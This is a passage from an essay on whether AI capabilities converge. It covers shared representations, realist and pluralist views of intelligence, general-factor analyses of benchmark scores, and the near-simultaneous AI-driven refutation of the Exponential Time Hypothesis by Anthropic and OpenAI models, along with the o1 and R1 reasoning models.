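This is probably the best evidence that nature, and not just human description, makes networks alike. But most of the image networks were first trained on everyday photographs. AstroPT, the one trained mainly on galaxies, followed the same trend, which is encouraging but is only one case. Borrell and colleagues also found an exception in the DINOv3 family, whose smaller networks are trained to imitate a large one. As these smaller networks increased in size, they became more like the large network and less like other networks, so what a network is trained to match can outweigh any general tendency toward a common representation.

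*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) trained the same vision design separately on 10 million ordinary images, 10 million microscope images of cells and 10 million satellite images, to compare the resulting networks with human brain activity. A stricter experiment could compare three such networks with one another, on pictures unlike any of their training data, to show how much of their agreement remains without common subject matter. Using different designs and training methods as well would remove two more shared causes of agreement.

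### Agreement is not the same as ability

The claim about minds concerns general ability, while a neighbour score measures only how a network sorts its inputs. The two may be related, since Huh and colleagues found that language models which matched vision networks more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But larger models tend to do better at everything, so this doesn't show that a shared representation causes the ability.

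Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, came closer to testing ability. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change. Li and colleagues built several with different visual components and found that the capable ones developed similar internal structures. They could also convert one model's internal features for use in another with limited loss of performance, so the similarity was useful as well as measurable. However, the models shared a basic design and a prediction objective, and Li and colleagues suggest that the shared objective makes them converge.

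*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a later astronomy study, examined 36 networks and found agreement that was much less useful. In all 139 comparisons between surveys of the sky, some layer showed more agreement about neighbouring galaxies than chance would produce, but larger networks did not agree more than smaller ones. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, from a network's representations of one telescope's images. The formula explained about half of the variation in redshift for that telescope.

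When Duraphe and colleagues applied the formula to another telescope's images of the same galaxies, it failed for every network. Its typical squared error was about 2.4 times that of guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. Two networks can place the same galaxies close together while redshift increases in a different direction in each. The researchers deliberately allowed no adjustment between telescopes, so the information may well have been present in a form that the formula could not use.

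A shared weakness can even make networks' representations similar. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models on molecules very different from their training data, nearly all of them predicted badly, yet their representations were unusually similar because they all left out much the same information.

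## Whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones

Learners can converge on a general ability only if one exists. Comparing networks' representations does not show whether one does, because two networks can sort photographs or galaxies in similar ways without sharing any wider skill.

### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard define two opposing positions. Intelligence realists hold that a single computational process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure. They argue that each process makes sense only in the setting that shaped it, so ranking a crow against a chatbot is meaningless.

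Realists and pluralists can disagree about the same facts, as they do about desert ants. An ant crossing featureless ground finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. In a forest, landmarks would work much better. A realist says the ant and a hiker who steers by landmarks both have approximate solutions to the same problem of finding a good route under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that people invented this problem when they described the ant, and that the ant and the hiker are doing different things. This reply is weaker for language models, because people do give them all the same problems.

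Realists and pluralists also interpret the scaling results differently. As developers add compute, models improve fairly smoothly on many kinds of task at once. Realists see this as progress toward one universal method. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft saw GPT-4's competence in mathematics, coding, medicine and law as a sign of an early, incomplete general intelligence. Pluralists answer that the training text contains patterns from all of these fields, and that developers have tuned their models to do well on their own tests. In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against treating each advance as a first step toward general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the Moon.

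Oldenburg and colleagues think more data will not settle some of these disagreements, because each side's assumptions determine how it interprets the results. That may be true of the ants, but the two positions make different predictions about AI. If one process underlies every skill, training a model in one field should improve it in unrelated fields, whereas if the skills are separate, the model should improve only in the fields its training covers.

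Full pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The contingent view requires only the weaker claim that an AI system's skills have separate causes and that people therefore have to produce each one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

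*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that requires only counting. The theorem shows that no learner beats another on average over all possible problems.

Suppose a problem consists of n questions, each with k possible answers. There are k^n possible answer sheets. A learner that has seen the answers to m questions can rule out all but k^(n−m) of them. For any question it has not seen, each possible answer appears on exactly k^(n−m−1) of the remaining sheets. If all the sheets are equally likely, the probability of each answer is

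k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k

so the learner can do no better than guess. With three yes-or-no questions, for example, there are eight answer sheets. After two answers, two sheets remain, and they disagree about the third question.

In a larger example from the paper, the questions and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would say 0. But if you keep only the remainder after division by 19, the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. Of the 19¹⁶ rules that fit, exactly as many send 0 to 9 as send it to 0.

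Even if simple rules have usually worked in the past, that is a reason to expect them to work again only if future problems resemble past ones, and the same counting argument applies to a sequence of problems. Evolution does not solve this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population that contains creatures following every possible rule in equal numbers. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those that answer with the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have a perfect record, but only 1 in 19 of them will survive a test on a new number.

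Yudkowsky's argument that training makes minds converge by correcting their mistakes has a gap. Correction makes learners agree about the cases they have met, but they will also agree about new cases only if they start with a bias toward similar kinds of rules. Natural selection probably started with such a bias, since simple molecular circuits form more easily than complicated ones.

### Universal intelligence and universal induction

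Since real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones, a learner can do better by expecting regularity. In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter built a preference for regularity into a definition of universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every such environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs a program 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. The theorem does not apply, because the weights are uneven.

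Oldenburg and colleagues treat this formula as realist because it puts all environments on a single scale. But it measures only what an agent achieves. An agent could score highly with one powerful method or with an enormous collection of separate tricks, so being able to measure intelligence universally does not imply that it has a universal mechanism.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, comes closer to a mechanism. It considers every program that might be producing the data, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), and shifts weight toward those that predict well. Suppose some rival method of prediction can be written as a program L bits long. The mixture includes that program, so the probability M that it gives to the whole run of data is at least 2^(−L) times the rival's probability P:

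M ≥ 2^(−L) P

Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M ≤ −log₂ P + L

The left side is the mixture's total prediction error in bits. It can exceed the rival's error by at most L bits, no matter how much data there is. If the rival is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's extra error over a million observations averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because there is no general way to identify the programs that will never finish. Solomonoff induction still shows that a single learner could in principle do about as well as every specialist in the long run.

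The main objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language had the cubic rule above as a built-in instruction, that rule could be the shortest one that fits, and the learner would expect 0 to go to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any preference looks like a preference for simplicity in some language.

The standard answer is that a program of some fixed length, c bits, can translate one language into another, so two Solomonoff learners that start with different languages will differ by at most about c bits in their total error. If a computer could simulate the process that produces the data, learners that start with a wide range of languages end up making the same predictions. But c can be very large, and until the learners have seen enough data to outweigh it, they may disagree about nearly everything. Because the mathematics doesn't establish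 when the learners will converge, we can't use it to predict whether real systems with limited data will.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that learners should prefer rules that are easy to reach from what they already have, rather than rules that are simple by an absolute standard. They call this starting point an "information vantage point". For example, someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the title to reproduce the text. They prove that a rival can beat the ideal learner at a given vantage point only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. A program listing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write it this year. They think the best AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, although they call their evidence preliminary.

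On this answer, the contingent view is partly right, because a language model's starting point depends largely on what people happen to have written. Two civilisations with different libraries could both build excellent learners, and those learners would be justified in drawing different conclusions from the same observations until enough new data arrived.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

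The same issue led to a public argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence makes no sense as a concept because human intelligence is specialised. He added that people play chess badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. He later made the argument about specialisation with Goldfeder and colleagues.

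Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and distinguished general from universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but held that a brain could still, in theory, learn anything computable. He also thought LeCun had missed what was impressive about chess, which is that people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

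The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says he has no doubt machines will eventually match people in every domain, and that his objection is to the word "general". Hassabis could accept most of this position.

LeCun and Hassabis still disagree about how much it matters that a system could learn anything in theory. LeCun discusses the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s to solve any problem that could be stated as a search for an answer that can be checked. But such searches quickly become enormous. A salesman visiting 20 cities and returning to the first has about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and adding another city multiplies that number by 20. Being able to solve a problem eventually is therefore a very weak kind of generality, and many simple machines have it. Hassabis's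 point about the 747 is better, because people designed it in a reasonable time without having evolved for the task, though centuries of accumulated engineering deserve part of the credit.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch made a stronger claim than Hassabis. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Memory and speed limit them, but tools can extend both, so people could in principle understand anything a superintelligence could. This resembles Ruthenis's all-or-nothing threshold. Deutsch, however, rejects the idea that minds extract knowledge from data. He argues that they guess at explanations and then criticise them, so better prediction alone would not produce a universal explainer. People who believe in a single general ability can therefore still disagree about whether current AI is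 on the way to it.

### One number for each model

Researchers can also look for a general ability in models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

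GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)) = 1/1.20, or 83%. The last column below applies the same formula to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 34% |
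| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |

o1 and GPT-5 score about the same on WinoGrande but clearly differ on a harder test. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The predictions are fairly good. They account for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. But Ho and colleagues assume that one number is enough, which they acknowledge isn't strictly true. Their formula implies that a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all of them, and real models don't always do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test of working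 out where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

The problem is more serious when the comparison includes people. Someone with no scientific training can beat many language models at abstract visual puzzles but lose badly to the same models on graduate-level chemistry, and no single number can describe both results.

### How much one factor explains

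Psychologists have studied this kind of pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers now usually estimate such a factor by finding the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between test-takers. In people, it typically explains 40% to 60% of that variation.

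Several groups have applied similar methods to AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% with a small set of well-known tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half with newer benchmarks that included video and long computer tasks.

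| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out. A set of models from different years will therefore show a strong general factor whatever the reason for progress. To remove the trend over time, Krakauer compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Models that scored higher than expected on one test still tended to do so on the others.

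These percentages carry less information than they seem to. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the main factor explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With the trend removed, Krakauer's five tests had an average correlation of 0.71, and the formula gives a share of (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77%, which matches the table. The factor mostly restates the average correlation, so we can't use it to identify a cause that we couldn't identify from the correlations themselves.

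Scores on different benchmarks are nonetheless strongly correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If skills in different fields were unrelated, we would expect the second figure to be much lower.

### What is left over

Epoch AI also found a second factor, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the factor "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding, which suggests that a company's priorities can shape a model's abilities, although the general factor is far larger.

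Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's relative strength in software has lasted through most generations, but that its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of what Epoch's general index would predict for mathematics. Anthropic may have trained them more on mathematics, or improvements elsewhere may have carried over, but we cannot tell which from the scores. We also cannot tell from them whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics or at software, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

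Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the share of variation in scores that it explained fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But the later group has only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would give a main factor that explains about 60% on average, close to the 64% he found. Krakauer describes these results as provisional.

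He also reports that once he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden, but much of it follows from arithmetic. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it leaves five remainders that nearly cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −1/4. It is more informative that competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises, though these pairings come from only 19 models.

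Learning ability may be a more serious exception. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test built on a complex board game, and reported that AI systems struggle to improve with experience. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge intelligence by how quickly a system adapts, so this weakness matters more to them than a low score in any one subject. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

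### Correlation without a single mechanism

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander explains how abilities can be correlated without having a single source. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, whether the test is lifting weights, gripping or wrestling. We can say this without believing that the body contains a substance called strength. People with strong arms usually have strong legs because health, age, hormones and exercise affect every muscle. The word "strength" is useful because these abilities go together, but it is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win some tests.

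Alexander thinks intelligence works in the same way. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 for the grip strengths of a person's two hands. He defends the concept of intelligence and expects larger networks with more data to keep improving at most things. But his comparison also shows that they could do so without the simple core that Yudkowsky describes.

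The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point mathematically in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 small skills that vary independently from one model to the next, and each test draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests will share about 640 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8. This is higher than most correlations between AI benchmarks, yet these imaginary models have no general ability. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims only that skills overlap substantially, and in Thomson's example, overlap alone produces a general factor.

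Developers could produce the same pattern of correlated scores even if the skills did not overlap. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance at everything, with a "contingent" world, in which each skill takes separate work but developers do all of it because customers want models with many abilities. In the contingent world, a company with more money can improve every skill at once. If differences in overall spending account for three-quarters of the variation in each score, and the rest is independent, any two scores will have a correlation of 0.75. Differences in compute and training text could also make scores rise and fall together.

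The choice of systems strengthens the correlation further. Ho and colleagues concentrated on models that developers had not tuned heavily for one benchmark, and Epoch AI's index requires scores on at least four benchmarks. These rules are sensible for comparing general-purpose models, but they exclude systems such as a chess program that beats every human player and can do nothing else. The general factor therefore describes the kind of system that companies have chosen to build and provides little evidence about what other kinds are possible.

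Ho and colleagues tested whether developers had inflated their scores by training for particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks on which at least one major company had published a result with benchmarks on which no company had. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, while the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is some evidence against narrow tuning to publicised benchmarks, but it does not rule out the contingent world, because a company that trains its models broadly on coding will also improve their scores on obscure coding tests.

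A direct test would be to give otherwise identical models extra training in one field, then measure them in fields that share as little as possible with it. Epoch AI proposes the related check of finding an unusual benchmark and seeing whether scores on it follow the general factor. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

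AI companies are paying for specialised practice environments for many different industries, which would be less necessary if skill in one field carried over freely to the rest. Epoch AI thinks this is stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but notes that companies might buy these environments even if skills transferred very well. If skills transfer poorly, AI could still keep improving in every field at once, but only while developers could afford to pay for each improvement separately.

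## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: one refutation from two AI companies

If a developer has to work on each new skill separately, it matters whether rivals working independently get the same results. In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within about a day of each other. Theoretical computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years.

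### The problem and the hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, called a clause, joins three variables or their opposites with "or". The question is whether any choice of values meets every condition. Here is a small example:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z)

The first clause fails only if all three variables are false. The second fails only if x and y are true and z is false, and the third only if x is false and y and z are true. These rule out three of the 2³ = 8 possible settings, so five satisfy the formula. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether at least one setting works. Counting all the settings that work is a harder problem, called #3-SAT.

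A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, too many to try one by one. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method whose running time grows as 1.618^n for n variables. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Ignoring constant factors, the 1985 method would take about 8 × 10²⁰ steps for 100 variables, and the record method about 4 × 10¹¹. The record method still takes exponential time, with the work doubling for every 2.6 extra variables.

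The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas. Under ETH, people might lower the base from 1.307 to 1.2 or 1.1, but they could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that researchers cared about ETH because it implied that many other problems were hard too. For example, it implied that no algorithm could find k points in a network that are all connected to one another much faster than the obvious method does.

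OpenAI's algorithm breaks the limit. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

Up to a constant factor, the exponent is n divided by √(log n)/log log n. This divisor grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0. But the divisor grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.5 for a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables and about 7.5 for one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

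The algorithm is impractical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of the paper's two versions just tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses; the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The result also leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

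### Two discoveries a day apart

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. A follow-up paper, *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), dates the first version of OpenAI's manuscript to 17 October and a revision to 25 October. OpenAI published its proof on 26 October, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). Anthropic released its paper shortly afterwards, also with a Lean proof.

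Anthropic's paper describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. The dates support this, since each company had its result more than a week before the other published anything. They don't rule out a rumour, since employees of the two companies know one another and a hint that somebody had refuted ETH would have been very useful. But a rumour on 16 October would have had to reach the other company within a day to explain the match.

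Others soon simplified the proof. Shiva Kintali posted a shorter account of OpenAI's argument on 26 October, and Ryan O'Donnell had posted another by 28 October. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. Kintali, O'Donnell, Mazor and Pass all knew that ETH was false before they started, so their work is not further independent discovery.

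### The same theorem by different routes

Two correct proofs can't reach opposite conclusions, so if ETH is false, the models' shared conclusion doesn't show whether progress is channelled. Their methods and timing are more informative, because those could have differed.

Both models solved the harder problem of counting solutions instead of just looking for one, and *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) notes that both results cover clauses of any fixed length, not just three. The central steps of the two proofs look different, however. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that Anthropic's algorithm turns the whole formula into a single algebraic problem called a clique sum. This problem uses a network in which every point is joined to every other. Each link carries a short string of bits, and each point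 has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its links. The task is to multiply the points' numbers together and add up the products for all possible choices of strings.

According to Kintali, OpenAI's proof has four main ingredients. The first is sparsification, a technique from around 2000 that breaks a formula into a manageable number of formulas with few clauses. The others are limiting how often each variable occurs, replacing part of the problem using what Kintali calls spectral methods, and recovering the exact count by interpolation, which reconstructs a formula from its values at chosen points. Anthropic's reference list instead includes work on tensors (tables of numbers with many dimensions) and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

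So these were probably two different proofs of one theorem, much as Newton and Leibniz developed different versions of calculus. The methods may turn out to be more similar than they look, though. The follow-up to Anthropic's algorithm counts solutions to a related problem with m clauses in time 2^(O(m/√(log m))), which has the same square root of a logarithm as OpenAI's bound. Two methods that save about the same amount often share a hidden structure, and theorists may need some time to find out whether these do.

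### What the two models had in common

Unlike the Americas and Eurasia, the two models were not isolated from each other, because both almost certainly learned from the same published mathematics. Among the 92 works that Anthropic's paper cites is a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski, *The asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture are not both true*. It showed that a plausible conjecture about tensors, if true, would disprove a plausible conjecture about how hard the set cover problem is. Researchers had therefore already begun using tensors to challenge conjectures like ETH, and a model trained on the whole literature would have picked this up.

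The companies also build their models in similar ways. Both use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, often in mathematics, and both use Lean, whose main library of formal mathematics comes from a single community of volunteers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and staff still move between AI companies.

Even the prompts could be a shared cause. "No human input" describes the search for the algorithm, but people presumably still chose the problem. A request to refute ETH would contain more information than a request to settle it, because most theorists expected ETH to be true and would have looked for a proof. If both companies asked for a refutation, the similar prompts explain part of the agreement between their results.

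In an earlier case, two proofs shared a cause because both groups used the same AI model. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in 2026 a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California each produced a proof with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though they used it in different ways. If one group had given up, the other's success would have shown that the people were replaceable, but not whether the model was. The refutation of ETH at least involved two models from separate companies.

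How remarkable the ETH match is also depends on how many problems the companies tried. Samoilova (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models simultaneously refuted the exponential time hypothesis*, an article in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, notes that an internal OpenAI model had already solved 372 problems from various fields of mathematics. When two companies work through hundreds of famous problems with similar tools, some of their successes will coincide by chance. To judge the match, we would need to know which problems both companies attempted and how many of those only one solved.

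### Why nobody found it earlier

If two researchers had each been equally likely to refute ETH on any day between 1999 and 2026, the chance of both succeeding within a day of each other would be about 1 in 3,300. So something must have made the refutation much easier to find in the autumn of 2026, and the obvious candidate is that both companies' models had just become good enough to find it.

This supports the channelled view less than it might seem to. The two discoveries coincided because two companies had spent enormous sums on chips, staff and training, and had raced each other closely enough to reach the same level of ability at the same time. Once such models existed, the refutation was close to automatic, and it was cheap. Claude's search took 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels, which would cost $350 at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged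 for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. An internal model may cost several times as much to run, but the search would still be a negligible part of the effort.

The elementary proof by Mazor and Pass is a problem for the view that discoveries arrive soon after they become possible. If 18 pages of elementary mathematics are enough, people could in principle have written them years earlier. But a short proof can still be very hard to find, and many people had tried to solve 3-SAT faster. Another Computational Complexity post, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), reproduces notes from two years earlier on why theorists believe that certain problems are hard. For several of these problems, one reason is that many people have tried and failed, which the notes describe as worth mentioning but "not mathematical evidence".

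Those failures were weaker evidence than they looked, because people mostly searched elsewhere. A researcher who wants a faster 3-SAT algorithm will try to lower 1.307, and will discard a method that gives no benefit until the formula has more variables than the universe has atoms. Theorists who believed ETH also had little reason to look for a counterexample, and could publish useful papers by assuming there was none. Textbooks spread the belief, which became a shared cause of the failure to find a refutation. As with the hot-air balloon, everything needed may have been available long before anyone put it together.

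The refutation therefore fits a mixed account. Logic fixed the answer, and two well-equipped companies could find it independently. But a large and capable field did not find it for 27 years, and the delay seems to have been due as much to people's expectations as to the difficulty of the mathematics.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Neither company could read the other's answer in the ETH case. In an earlier case, one company had seen another's product before releasing its own. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and the full o1 scored 79.2%.

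OpenAI had announced that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and had published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with longer reasoning. It didn't publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek therefore knew roughly what the approach was and that it worked, but had to find out for itself what to reward and how.

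Its answer was surprisingly simple. For each problem with a checkable solution, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer gets a reward r, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. (There was a further reward for laying the answer out properly.) Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

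If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME. DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do, but gave up on both. In 2023 OpenAI had published a paper in favour of grading steps, so DeepSeek had been partly misled by what it read.

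Much of the rest was already public. In 2022, researchers at Google had shown that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and a team at Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own successful reasoning. DeepSeek had published its formula for comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. After R1's release, OpenAI's Mark Chen wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

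OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data included text from OpenAI's models. Even if this was unintentional, it weakens the case that DeepSeek's work was independent of OpenAI's.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, provides better evidence that the recipe was easy to find. On the same day that R1 came out, it released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model also trained without tree search or grading separate steps. The two companies had presumably not copied each other, but both had seen o1, and the most valuable thing they learned from it may have been that such a recipe was worth looking for.

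American export controls made DeepSeek's work harder without preventing it. From October 2022, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the leading H100 in most AI work but exchanges data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. A year later, the government barred the H800 too. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. The controls denied DeepSeek fast connections and, more importantly, large numbers of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

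### Designs that several groups invented

AI researchers also invent the same components repeatedly. An April 2026 survey of AI architectures counts 14 design features that groups invented three or more times. As with the older lists of multiple discoveries, that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many features only one group invented and how broadly the survey defines its categories.

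The larger difficulty is whether the two efforts were independent. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar designs within days of each other. Both divide a long text into blocks and let the model attend closely only to the blocks that seem relevant. The two companies had read the same papers, used similar chips, and faced the same problem of processing long texts with less computation.

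Older cases are stronger because the inventors had less in common. The best example is backpropagation, the method for calculating how each parameter of a network affects its error. Seppo Linnainmaa published its mathematical core in his 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos developed it for other purposes in the 1970s, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions for neural networks in 1985. The following year, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the account that made it famous. As the channelled view predicts, people in separate fields with different aims arrived at the same procedure, largely because it follows from the chain rule of calculus. The 16 years between Linnainmaa's thesis and widespread use also show that people who need an invention can go a long time without hearing about it.

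### Would others build it nearly as fast?

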